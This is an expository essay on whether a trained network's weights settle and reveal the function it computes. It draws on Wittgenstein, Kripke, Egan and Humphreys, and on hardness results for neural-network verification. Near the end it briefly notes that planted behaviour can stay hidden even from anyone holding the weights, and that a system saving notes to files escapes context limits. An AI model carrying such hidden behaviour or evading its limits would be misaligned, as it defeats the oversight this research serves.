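The question in the last row is like the one about the next prime. We have a procedure that determines the answer, but a computer that had run a billion billion texts a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^36. Our position is worse than with the prime, because no theorem guarantees that such a text exists. If we had one, though, we could confirm it with a single forward pass, just as we can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591. The chance that someone will find one by a better method than trying every text depends on the network. Theorems about hardness concern how much such methods can help in general.

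Sometimes a question has a shortcut that is easy to see. Aaronson asks whether 432,150 is composite. It is generally hard for a person to tell whether a large number is composite, but anyone who notices that this one ends in 0 knows at once. Similarly, the signs of the weights in Bollig's second network gave a shortcut to the lower bound on its outputs. Someone who overlooked them could test inputs for years without ever being sure of the bound.

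Aaronson also notes that a person may have an algorithm for a function without knowing that it computes that function. If a network with weights as untidy as those of Bollig's second network happened to return the larger of its two inputs every time, its owner would have a fast method for finding the larger of two numbers and might not know it. The weights give us an algorithm for the computed function, but we need a further argument, covering all inputs, to show that it is also an algorithm for the target function.

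One objection to using the test here is that complexity theory describes how work grows as problems get larger, and GPT-2 has a fixed size. Strictly speaking, 10^4814 runs is a constant, like the roughly 10^60 steps Aaronson mentions for perfect play on an ordinary chessboard, and complexity theory counts a constant as fast. Aaronson replies that growth rates have usually been a good guide to problems of fixed size. For a single network, we can also compare the number of runs directly with the number that computers could carry out, as the table does.

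### The machine that seems to contain its movements

A network's outputs can seem to be already there in its weights. Ludwig Wittgenstein examines a similar thought about machines in sections 193 and 194 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he remarks that a machine's action "seems to be there in it from the start". We show somebody a drawing of a machine and expect them to work out how the parts will move. We then come to think of the future movements as objects lying in a drawer, which we only have to take out.

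Wittgenstein points out that when we predict what an actual machine will do, we do not normally talk as if its movements could not fail. We remember that its parts can bend, break off or melt. The movements seem fixed beyond all possibility of failure only when we use the machine, or a drawing of it, as a symbol for a certain way of moving.

GPT-2's arithmetic allows only one result for each input, but the weights file does not contain a table of those results, which would be far too large to fit. Wittgenstein makes a related remark about a teacher who orders a pupil to add 2 repeatedly and says he "already knew" that the pupil should write 1002 after 1000. The teacher need not have thought of that step. His claim means something like "if you had asked me, I would have said 1002". A person with the weights can make the same kind of claim about GPT-2's output on an untried text, as long as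 "if you had asked me" allows time to run the model.

The pupil in Wittgenstein's example continues the series correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil says he went on in the same way. The examples he had seen did not rule out his way of continuing. Network C is similar, since it matches |x| up to 1000 and then rises by 2 at each step.

Saul Kripke's 1982 book centres on this question. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, he presented the argument as Wittgenstein's "as it struck Kripke", and many readers doubt that Wittgenstein held it in that form. Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now works out 68 + 57, answering 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they had always meant "quus", a function that equals the sum if both numbers are below 57 and equals 5 otherwise.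 All their past answers fit both functions, and they gave themselves "only a finite number of examples", in the words of a passage reproduced in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*.

Kripke rejects the reply that the person was disposed to answer 125 all along. He argues that our dispositions are finite too, because some numbers are too long for any brain to take in. People also make mistakes, so what they would answer can differ from what they should answer. Pointing to a machine that adds does not help. Gandon (2019), in *Die Machine als Symbol ihrer Wirkungsweise*, explains that Kripke distinguishes a machine's program from the concrete thing "made of metal and gears (or transistors and wires)". The concrete thing sometimes breaks down, but we can call what it does a breakdown only if we already know which program it was supposed to follow.

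Gandon doubts that Wittgenstein had programs in mind. The machines in Wittgenstein's remarks are made of pins, sockets, pistons and cranks, and he was comparing machines with rules by 1930, before he met Alan Turing. Gandon traces the comparison to kinematics as the German engineer Franz Reuleaux developed it. Kinematics assumes that parts are perfectly rigid, so their shapes and arrangement determine every movement, as in geometry. On Gandon's reading, Wittgenstein objects to philosophers who take kinematics as a model for all rules, not to kinematics itself.

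Both readings distinguish a mechanism with perfectly rigid parts from one whose parts can bend. A forward pass in exact arithmetic is like the first, and the chip that carries it out is like the second.

### When the rule is on file and the inputs are finite

Kripke's sceptic looks for a fact that settles which function a person meant, and finds only past answers and dispositions. A trained network's weights, which are stored in a file, settle which function it computes, so anyone who has them does not need to extrapolate from its earlier outputs.

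A sceptic's doubt about what settles the meaning of "add" and "multiply" in the instructions applies equally to a shopkeeper's sums. Wittgenstein observes that mathematicians do not come to blows over whether somebody has obeyed a rule. He responds to the paradox by saying that we can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that we show this grasp in how we apply the rule in actual cases.

Addition covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, so no list of examples could include them all. But GPT-2's table of outputs is finite, so a definite procedure would answer any question about how the model behaves on all inputs. We fail to answer such questions only because we have no procedure that anyone could finish.

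In practice this helps only people who have the weights. Customers who use a model through a website see some of its outputs but not the rule. Those outputs are a tiny fraction of the full table of inputs and outputs, and countless functions fit them, so these customers are in much the same position as Kripke's sceptic.

The sceptic's argument also applies fully to the target function. The training examples are like the sums a person has done in the past, and they may fit |x| and network C equally well. Developers who meant |x| therefore cannot show it by pointing to the examples. The weights only determine what the network does. To say what it should do at 1001, the developers need something else, such as a written specification or their own judgement.

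An output can therefore be wrong in two ways. If a chip computes network C at 1001 and returns 7 because of an electrical fault, it has malfunctioned relative to the forward pass. If it returns 1002, as the formula does, the hardware has worked correctly, and the output is an error only relative to a target that people chose. Buijsman draws a similar line in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, where he argues that a trained system is an abstract mathematical object that the computer merely implements. The two give the same answers as long as the code has no bugs and the hardware works properly. Because of this condition, he thinks we should not speak of causes inside the abstract system, though there are causes in the chip.

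### Naming the function a system computes

If a trained network is a mathematical object, saying which function it computes may seem to explain its behaviour. The philosopher Frances Egan has defended such an account for the sciences of the mind. In her view, we give a computational explanation by naming the mathematical function a system computes, and we understand this function independently of the system.

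Her standard example comes from David Marr's theory of vision. According to Marr, cells early in the visual system apply an operation called the Laplacian of a Gaussian, which blurs an image and then measures how abruptly the brightness changes around each point. People who know the mathematics can understand this operation without knowing anything about eyes. Once they learn that the cells perform it, they can predict that an evenly grey wall will produce no response and that the response will change sign at an edge.

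Network A fits this account very well. It computes the absolute value, a function that schoolchildren understand without having heard of neurons, and knowing this lets us predict every output. Nobody has a comparable description of GPT-2. We can say loosely that it continues text, but the only exact specification of its function is its own forward pass. Saying that GPT-2 computes the function its forward pass defines is true but seems uninformative.

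A defender of the weights can answer that the specification consists only of numbers and operations, with no reference to a chip, company or training text. It therefore defines a function that would exist even if nobody had built the system. Mathematicians, too, have often started with a bare specification and come to understand a function by proving things about it. For example, they define the Airy function, which physicists use to describe the light near a rainbow, as a solution of y″ = xy. On this view, GPT-2's function is a legitimate mathematical function about which people have so far proved little. Some philosophers go further and treat the weights themselves as an explanation. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, quote Gualtiero Piccinini's suggestion that a set of weights explains a capacity of a neural system if the system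 has the capacity because it operates according to those weights.

The best reply on the other side is that Egan requires us to understand the function independently, which takes much more than being able to define it independently. Learning that some cells compute the Laplacian of a Gaussian gives us predictions about all images at once, but after learning that a computer is running GPT-2's function, we still have to run the function to find its outputs. Piccinini's form of explanation also cites the same weights whether the continuation is sensible or absurd. The comparison with the Airy function is weak, because its equation has about four symbols, and mathematicians have derived from it how the function behaves for all large x.

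The second reply seems right on Egan's own terms, because naming a function explains a system only by connecting it with something we already understand. This could change if people prove more about GPT-2's function. Her account can also apply to parts of a network. If researchers show that some of a model's neurons add numbers by rotating positions on a circle, as Gyges reports, they have named a function that people understand independently of the model, at least for the inputs where the description holds.

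### Proofs that nobody can read through

Buijsman observes that the easiest way to find out what a trained system would do with a different input is to run it on that input. People learn nearly all the mathematical facts about a network by having a computer calculate them. Similarly, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken relied on a computer in 1976 to prove the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border always differ. Their proof reduced the infinitely many possible maps to nearly two thousand configurations, which took a computer more than a thousand hours to check.

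The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was a new kind of proof, if it was a proof at all. Until then, mathematicians had been able to read a proof through and check each step. People who accept the four-colour theorem rely partly on a machine, as they do in an experiment. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem meant changing the concept of proof. One can object that long calculations by hand also depend on fallible workers, and that a long proof is no less valid than a short one. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof-checking program could verify in full. This gave people better grounds for trusting the result, though they still could not read through all the cases.

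The trace of GPT-2 on a full-length text is a proof of the same sort. A person doing one multiplication a minute would need about 1.9 million years to do a trillion of them. So even the answer to a question about a single input, the kind of question the weights are most useful for, depends on trusting a machine.

But the four-colour calculation establishes something about every map, while a trace establishes a network's output for only one input. A computer-checked proof that GPT-2 never gives "Tuesday" a probability above 0.99 would settle a question about all inputs, even if no person could read the proof and nobody had surveyed the function. So we can know a general fact about a function without surveying it, if we have a proof and good reason to trust whatever checked it.

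### Epistemic opacity

In 2009, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". So the same process may be opaque to one person and not to another, and it may stop being opaque after a discovery. Buijsman and Durán apply this definition to machine learning.

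Whether a process is opaque under this definition depends largely on which elements count as relevant. If we want to know what GPT-2 outputs for one text, the relevant elements are the input, the weights and the operations. We can look up any of them and repeat any step, but nobody can go through them all. The process is transparent if knowing the elements means being able to retrieve each one quickly, as Aaronson's account suggests, and opaque if it means having taken them all in. If we want to know why the model preferred one word to another, the relevant elements presumably include the patterns it relies on. Buijsman and Durán call machine learning models highly opaque because it is extremely difficult to tell which patterns a model uses.

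Humphreys held that scientists have to learn to evaluate opaque methods that "transcend our own abilities", rather than avoid them. Buijsman and Durán describe one way of doing so, which Durán developed with Nico Formanek. On this view, we are justified in believing the result of a computer simulation if the simulation is reliable, whether or not we can follow it. Evidence of reliability can come from validation tests, robustness checks, a record of success and expert judgement. Other philosophers, including John Symons and Ramón Alvarado, want trust in simulations to rest on established theory as well.

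Evidence of reliability usually comes from particular cases, and it may not carry over to others. Buijsman and Durán describe a network that researchers trained to replace a computationally demanding part of a climate model. It was highly accurate on its tests but failed once the sea surface was more than 4 kelvin warmer. They also cite two structural biologists' remark that AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, accurately predicts the fold of a single chain of haemoglobin, although in nature that chain never exists on its own or without the iron-bearing molecule it holds. Both networks return a definite output in such cases, as GPT-2 does on a string of random tokens. The weights are enough to compute that output, but to learn that the climate network's predictions are inaccurate for a much warmer sea, researchers had to compare them with something other than the network.

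## Theorems on questions about all inputs

Trying every possible text on GPT-2 would take about 10^4814 forward passes, but someone who has the weights can also reason from them, as we did to prove that network A returns |x| for every number. Computer scientists have studied how far such reasoning can go when it must work for any network, not just one simple enough to understand at a glance. Even for simple questions about all inputs, the work seems to grow so fast with the size of the network that no general method could handle every large network. Researchers have proved this in some settings.

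### A method that always finishes

Each neuron in a ReLU network either passes on its sum (it is on) or returns 0 (it is off), so the network has only finitely many patterns of on and off neurons, even though it can take infinitely many inputs. Once we fix the pattern, the forward pass only multiplies by constants and adds, so the output is a linear function of the input, such as 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1. Standard methods can quickly determine whether a linear function reaches a given value somewhere in a region with flat sides. To find out whether any input in such a region gives an output above 5, we can therefore check the patterns one at a time.

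The two neurons in network A have four possible patterns, but the proof had only two cases because exactly one neuron is on for any x other than 0.

The difficulty is that each extra neuron can double the number of patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, so it has up to 2^300 patterns, about 2 × 10^90. With only five inputs, most of these patterns never occur, and a good method can rule out many of them at once. The question is whether any method can always rule out enough.

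### Easy to check, hard to find

Computer scientists usually count a method as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. The class NP contains the problems for which a person with the right hint can confirm a "yes" answer that fast. For example, it may be hard to find a school timetable without clashes, but it is easy to check a proposed timetable for them.

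The hardest problems in NP are the NP-complete ones. We can translate every problem in NP into any one of them, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of NP. Nobody has found such a method. Most experts believe none exists, but nobody has proved it.

Katz and colleagues stated that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has any input that meets given linear conditions (such as "x is between −10 and 10") and produces an output that meets other given linear conditions (such as "the output is above 11").

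A "yes" is quick to confirm because the hint is the input itself, and checking it takes a single forward pass. The input also has to be short enough to write down, but Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) note in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that for ReLU networks a short one always exists if there is one at all. So we can use the weights to check any proposed input, but they do not give us an input to propose.

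A "no" answer is harder to confirm, and people usually want it, since it means that a bad output never occurs. Most experts believe that some "no" answers to NP-complete problems have no short proof. If they are right, some networks never give a certain output, but no short proof of this exists.

### Writing a formula as a network

To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, Katz and colleagues translated logical formulas into networks. Here is a small example with two statements, a and b, each of which is true (1) or false (0):

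(a or b) and (not a or b) and (a or not b)

The parts in brackets are clauses, and the formula is true only if every clause is true. That happens only when a and b are both true.

Each clause becomes one neuron. Katz and colleagues compute it as 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of the clause's terms and "not a" counts as 1 − a. If no term is true, s is 0 and the result is 0. If one or more terms are true, the ReLU gives 0 and the result is exactly 1. Adding up the three clauses and simplifying gives a network:

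F(a, b) = 3 − ReLU(1 − a − b) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a)

The output is 3 when all three clauses are true and lower otherwise. If we add a fourth clause, (not a or not b), no values of a and b make all four clauses true, because the first three require a and b to be true and the fourth requires at least one of them to be false. The new network G is F plus 1 − ReLU(a + b − 1), and an output of 4 would mean that all four clauses are true.

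| a | b | F (three clauses) | G (four clauses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| ½ | ½ | 3 | 4 |

Among the four true-or-false combinations, F reaches 3 once and G never reaches 4, as expected. But a network also accepts fractions, and G returns 4 when both inputs are ½, which corresponds to no combination of true and false. The translation must therefore exclude fractions.

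Katz and colleagues add neurons to restrict an input x to 0 or 1, but the expression they print fails because it gives 0 when x is ½, which their condition allows. We can instead add neurons that compute ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x), the distance between x and ½, and require the result to be exactly ½. Only 0 and 1 satisfy this, so the theorem holds.

Two inputs give only four combinations to try, but a formula with 300 statements has 2^300. When each clause has up to three terms, deciding whether some combination makes the whole formula true is an NP-complete problem called 3-SAT. (With two terms per clause, as in the example, a fast method exists.) A fast method for deciding from the weights whether any given ReLU network can produce a certain output would therefore solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP quickly. It would also break most of the encryption in use today.

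The weights of the network G are all 1 or −1, and each neuron stands for one clause, so a reader can recover the formula from the weights. The same can be done with a network for 300 statements, but someone who knows exactly what each of its neurons does may still not know whether its output can ever reach its maximum.

### Questions that the weights can answer at a fixed depth

Another way to learn from a network's weights is to query them as we would a database. Database users can look up single entries, but they can also ask questions such as how many employees earn less than Anne. *Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Steegmans and Van den Bussche, 2024) compares two formal languages for querying networks. Grohe's later overview, *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (2026), includes questions about all inputs among the uses of such languages.

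One of the two languages treats the network as a black box. A query in it can use the function's value at any point and range over all real numbers, but it cannot refer to weights or neurons. One such query is whether the output stays within 0.1 of its value at a given input whenever the input changes by less than 0.01. All queries in this language are model-agnostic, so they have the same answers for networks A and B.

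The other language is close to SQL, the standard language for databases. Its queries can add, multiply and compare weights, but its variables can range only over the network's finitely many neurons. It can express a count of the neurons in the first layer, which the black-box language cannot. It is less obvious that it can express anything useful about all inputs, since its variables cannot range over them.

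Grohe and colleagues proved that, for networks with a fixed depth (number of layers) and a fixed number of inputs, the weight-reading language can express every black-box query that uses only linear arithmetic. Unlike the black-box language, it can also express the integral of the network's function, which gives the function's exact average over evenly spread inputs. For any one query in the weight-reading language, the time a computer needs to evaluate it grows at most as a fixed power of the network's size.

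This is consistent with the NP-completeness result, because the networks that encode formulas have one input for each statement, so longer formulas need more inputs. If the number of inputs and the depth both stay fixed, the number of on-off patterns that occur grows at most as a power of n, the number of neurons, which is much slower than 2^n. With one input and one layer, for example, each neuron switches on or off at one point, so the function consists of at most n + 1 straight pieces. But the power rises with the number of inputs, so the result is little help with photographs, which have thousands of inputs.

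Even with only one input, depth can greatly increase the number of straight pieces in a network's graph. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes to 1. Feeding its output into a copy of the same two neurons gives a graph with two peaks and four straight pieces. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces. A network of 20 copies, with 40 neurons, has 2^20 pieces, or just over a million, while 40 neurons in a single layer could give at most 41.

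In January 2026, Grohe and colleagues removed the limit on depth. The weight-reading language of 2024 cannot express running a network whose depth is not fixed in advance, because it cannot repeat a step as often as necessary, so they added a form of recursion. They proved that one restricted version of the new language remains fast to evaluate and can express every model-agnostic query that any fast method can answer, as long as the weights, in a suitably reduced form, are not too large. They also proved that some very simple model-agnostic queries are NP-complete, even for networks with a single input. So unless every problem in NP has a fast method, a more powerful way of reading the weights would not make these queries fast.

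### Networks that run repeatedly

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about questions that concern the function a computer program computes, not its text (such as how many lines it has). If the answer to such a question is yes for some programs and no for others, no procedure answers it correctly for every program. Computer scientists call these questions undecidable. They are harder than NP-complete questions, because even unlimited time would not help.

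Rice's theorem is about model-agnostic questions, those that depend only on the function a program computes and not on how the program is written. It does not show that such questions are undecidable for a single forward pass of a neural network, because it depends on programs that may run forever, and a forward pass always ends after a fixed number of steps. The method of trying every on-off pattern also always finishes.

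The situation changes if a network's output becomes its next input again and again. Bournez and colleagues studied ReLU networks that take four numbers between 0 and 1 and return four such numbers, with no more than four neurons in any hidden layer. They asked whether some starting point in one region ever leads to a point in another region. The answer depends on the limit on the number of steps:

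| Limit on the number of steps | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A limit written as tally marks | NP-complete |
| A limit written in binary digits | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | Undecidable |

A limit of a million steps takes a million tally marks to write, so the length of the run counts towards the size of the problem. In binary the same limit takes only 20 digits, so a short question can be about an enormously long run. NEXP is like NP, except that the hint and the time to check it may grow exponentially. Mathematicians have proved that no fast method exists for NEXP-complete problems.

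If the number of steps is unlimited, we can still confirm that some starting point reaches the region by finding one and running the network until it gets there. But if none does, no procedure is guaranteed to establish that.

Bournez and colleagues prove these results by making a network imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape and can carry out any calculation that a real computer can. The network has to store the whole tape in a few numbers. Ordinary binary digits would not work, because 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number but represent different tapes. Reading the first digit would also require a jump in the output, which a ReLU network cannot produce.

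They therefore write each 0 on the tape as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3, in base 4. The tape 101 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 0.859375 in decimal. A tape that starts with 0 gives a number no greater than 1/2, and a tape that starts with 1 gives a number of at least 3/4. This gap lets the network tell the two apart using a continuous function.

Most points between 0 and 1 do not represent any tape, but questions about networks usually cover every point in a region. The fourth number marks the invalid points by rising above 0 as soon as the network reads an invalid digit, and it never returns to 0. The question of whether the network can reach a target with its fourth number still at 0 therefore covers only genuine calculations.

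Since one Turing machine can imitate all the others, the construction also gives a single network for which no procedure can answer every question about where its runs end up, even given all the network's weights and unlimited time.

This strongest result depends on exact arithmetic. If a chip stores each of the four numbers in 32 bits, there are only 2^128 possible combinations, or about 3 × 10^38, so every run must start repeating within that many steps. A procedure could then answer the question, though it might take far too long.

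The NP-complete cases are less fragile. The problem is NP-complete even for one pass through a ReLU network with four neurons in each layer, if the network may be deep. Bournez and colleagues also proved a result for smooth activation functions, including GELU, which GPT-2 uses. With six neurons in each layer, the problem remains NP-complete even if an answer only has to be right to within a stated tolerance.

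### Transformers and texts of any length

Large language models are transformers, in which each position in the text gathers information from other positions through an operation called attention. Attention scores every other position and, in practice, mixes information from all of them, giving more weight to those with higher scores. To make proofs manageable, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, analysed a simpler version called unique hard attention, in which each position copies information only from the position with the highest score, or from the leftmost or rightmost of the tied positions if there is a tie.

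Bergsträßer and colleagues studied transformers that classify text, as a spam filter does, rather than generate it. Such a transformer reads a text of any length and accepts it if a certain number at the end is positive. Each stored value has a fixed number of bits, as on a real chip. They proved that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept exactly the same texts.

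EXPSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most exponentially with the size of the problem. The hardest of these are called EXPSPACE-complete, and mathematicians have proved that no fast method can solve them. Under common assumptions, the best method for these two problems takes doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

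The reason is that a small transformer can insist on a very long text. An example in their paper uses texts made of numbered blocks:

0000a#0001b#0010c# … 1111b#

The transformer checks that the numbers count up by one from 0000 to 1111, and that each letter may follow the one before it, since only certain pairs are allowed, such as a followed by b. The shortest text that passes has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols. With 20-digit numbers, which require only a slightly larger transformer, the shortest text would have about 23 million symbols. Bergsträßer and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this idea to build small transformers that count up to 2^(2^N), where the transformer's size grows only moderately with N. For N = 10, 2^(2^N) is about 10^308.

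They also compared transformers with finite automata, which are like flow charts that read a text one symbol at a time and follow the matching arrow. To find out whether an automaton accepts at least one text, we only need to check whether the arrows lead from the start to an accepting box. Every transformer of the kind they studied has an equivalent automaton, but for some transformers even the smallest one is doubly exponentially larger than the transformer, so nobody could write it out.

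### What a fixed context window changes

Real language models have a context window, and a text of 10^308 symbols cannot fit into one. A transformer that accepts only texts longer than its window accepts none in practice. The EXPSPACE results are therefore partly about texts too long for any real model to take as input.

A fixed window makes the problem easier in theory, though not necessarily easy. The hint is a text that fits into the window, and the check is a forward pass, so the problem is in NP as long as the window's length counts in full towards the problem's size. In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) analysed state space models, an alternative to transformers that reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running list of numbers. Whether such a model accepts any text is undecidable in general, because the numbers can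 grow without limit. If the text length is bounded and the bound counts in full towards the problem's size, the problem is NP-complete. They add that Sälzer and colleagues obtained similar results for transformers that read text without writing any.

A chatbot also runs its network repeatedly, once for each new token. The context window limits the number of runs, so the undecidable case does not arise within a single window. A system that can save notes to files and start again with an empty window has no such limit.

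### Worst cases and trained networks

The hard cases in these proofs are networks built to encode a formula or imitate a Turing machine. Training does not aim to produce such networks, so the ones people use may be much easier to analyse. Katz and colleagues made this point too. They expected their method to be slow in the worst case, but found that it could ignore many of the ReLUs in the ACAS Xu networks. They proved, for example, that the system always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away.

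Network C shows how a method can ignore neurons. Suppose we ask whether C ever differs from |x| for x between −10 and 10. In this range, the sum inside ReLU(x − 1000) lies between −1010 and −990, so the neuron is always off and C reduces to network A. For x between 0 and 2000, the sum can be positive or negative, so we have to split the problem into two cases, and C differs from |x| in one of them. Modern verifiers, programs that try to prove such properties, combine fast range calculations with splitting where the ranges don't determine whether a neuron is on or off.

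Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one, which had 553 networks and 3,618 tasks. Each task gives the verifier a network, a property and a time limit, and the verifier must prove the property or find an input that breaks it.

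| Networks in the competition | Number of weights | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | Every point in a box around the encodings of a sentence's variants gets the same label |
| ACAS Xu | About 13,000 | The advice is suitable for given ranges of aircraft positions and speeds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | An image keeps its label if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
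| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | An image keeps its label when someone changes between one pixel and all of them |

These are the sizes of the networks in the tasks, and a verifier may run out of time on any of them. The largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion weights, which makes it 11 times the size of VGG-16 and about 20,000 times the size of the vision transformers. Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights.

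The properties are also narrower than what people would like to prove about language models. Most of the tasks concern small changes to one image or measurement, so they cover all inputs in a tiny region. The sentence classifiers come closest to language, but a large language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier examines only the small network that takes this list as input. People would like to know whether any text makes a chatbot give dangerous advice, but nobody has a formula for "dangerous advice", just as Bollig noted that nobody has one for a picture of a dog.

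Still, the results on small networks give the objection some support. Ladner and colleagues report measurements on six image classifiers specially trained to be easier to verify. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 tasks and ran out of time on 2,994 of them, or about 5 per cent. The worst network's timeout rate was 14 per cent. So the verifier settled most questions about these networks, although the general problem is NP-complete.

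This success came with lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, two of the six networks were meant to withstand changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value. They labelled only about 57 per cent of the pictures correctly, and the verifier could certify only about 35 per cent as both correctly labelled and safe from such changes. Ordinary classifiers label well over 90 per cent correctly, but without such guarantees.

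How hard it is to answer a question about a function can also depend on which network computes it. One set of tasks in the competition comes from Relusplitter, a program that turns a network into one that computes the same function but is harder to verify. The identity that connected networks A and B shows how this is possible. Suppose a neuron's sum z always lies between 5 and 15, so that the neuron is always on. We can replace it with 10 + ReLU(z − 10) − ReLU(10 − z), which always equals z. But the two new neurons are sometimes on and sometimes off, so a verifier may have to split the problem into cases.

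One Claude-written verifier, Vibecheck, came second in 2026. Two people at Stony Brook University developed it in two months, mainly with the language model Claude Opus 4.8. Better tools of this kind may well extend what people can prove about trained networks. Researchers have also proved facts about some small trained networks by first working out how they operate. But the theorems apply to every possible method, including any that an AI system might invent. If no fast method exists for NP-complete problems, every verifier will be slow on some networks.

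Even if such networks never arose by accident, somebody might build one because it is hard to analyse. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, even full access to a network's weights need not reveal behaviour planted in it.

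## Theorems on what weights reveal about outputs, and outputs about weights

The hardness theorems concern methods that must work for every network, so some facts about a whole function can still be derived from the operations with little work. For example, GPT-2's next-token probabilities always add up to 1, as noted earlier. Some of these facts follow from the architecture and hold for almost any weights, while others depend on the particular weights that training produced.

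### Different prompts, different internal states

A transformer turns each input token into a list of numbers, which each layer updates. Researchers call the list at the last position, after the last layer, the last-token hidden state. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from this list alone. In the largest GPT-2, the list has 1,600 numbers.

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The absolute value is not injective, because −3 and 3 both give 3. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the map from prompts to last-token hidden states is almost surely injective. The map from prompts to next tokens cannot be injective, since GPT-2 has about 10^4814 possible prompts and only 50,257 tokens.

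The theorem covers all prompts that fit into the context window, under these assumptions:

- The vocabulary and the context window are finite, and each layer has at least one attention head (one unit that gathers information from other positions).
- The activation function is analytic, which means that near every point a power series gives its exact values. GELU is analytic, but ReLU is not, because of its corner at 0.
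- A random draw from a continuous distribution, such as the bell curve, sets the initial weights.
- Training takes finitely many steps of gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the weights. This function is analytic because every operation in the network is. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a page has no area. The distance is not zero everywhere, because some weights give the two prompts different hidden states. For example, if the prompts differ in their last token, some weights make the network pass on that token's embedding unchanged.

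So the set of weights that make these two prompts collide has zero volume. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the set of weights that make at least one pair collide also has zero volume, and a random draw has probability zero of landing in it. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that a training step can stretch or bend a region of weight settings but cannot flatten it to zero volume, so the probability of a collision is still zero after training.

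The condition on the activation function matters. Suppose a network has a single weight w and computes ReLU(w·x). For every negative w, the inputs 1 and 2 both give 0, so they collide for half of all weight settings. With GELU instead, they collide only when w is 0 or about −0.51.

A computer can store only finitely many weight settings, and a finite set of points has no volume. The theorem therefore does not strictly rule out collisions in real models, so we have to test for them. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and a mixed collection of texts, and compared the states for every pair, about 5 billion in all. They counted two states as colliding if they were within 10^−6 of each other, and found no collisions in any model. In four of the models, including Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair at any of the three reported layers was 0.001 apart.

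They also took the ten prompts with the closest states and extended each with every token in the vocabulary, one at a time. For Gemma 3 1B this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again with no collisions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, even after rounding the internal numbers to 8 bits.

These pairs are a tiny part of the total, and counting shows that collisions must occur on real computers once prompts are long enough. A list of 1,600 32-bit numbers can take about 10^15,400 values, more than the number of prompts GPT-2 accepts. But with GPT-2's vocabulary, a context of a million tokens allows about 10^4,700,000 prompts, so a model with that context and lists of this size would have to produce the same list for enormous numbers of prompts.

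Injectivity also lets Nikolaou and colleagues recover a prompt from the hidden states at all its positions in one layer. They try each token of the vocabulary in the first position until the state matches, then do the same for the second position, and so on. A prompt of 20 GPT-2 tokens takes at most about a million trials, although there are 10^94 such prompts. On the smallest GPT-2, they recovered all 100 test prompts of this length exactly, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. So a company that stores hidden states is in effect storing its users' text.

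Injectivity holds for random weights too, so, like the fact that the probabilities add up to 1, it gives no information about what training achieved. It also does not imply that a model uses everything in its prompt, because changing one word may alter the hidden state only slightly and leave the most probable next token unchanged.

### What one forward pass cannot compute

The architecture also limits what a transformer can compute in one pass. Computer scientists describe the limit with circuits, which are networks of gates that work on true-or-false values. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and returns whether at least k of them are true. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of these gates can solve using the same number of layers for every input length and a number of gates that grows at most as a fixed power of that length.

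Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 if the number of bits in its stored values grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. This is because a transformer processes all positions at the same time in a fixed number of layers, and threshold circuits of fixed depth can carry out the additions, multiplications, divisions and exponentials in each layer. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, showed that the limit holds even if the number of bits grows as the square of the length, which means a million bits per number for a text of 1,000 tokens.

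Chiang's example of an excluded task is to work out whether a formula such as this one is true, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false:

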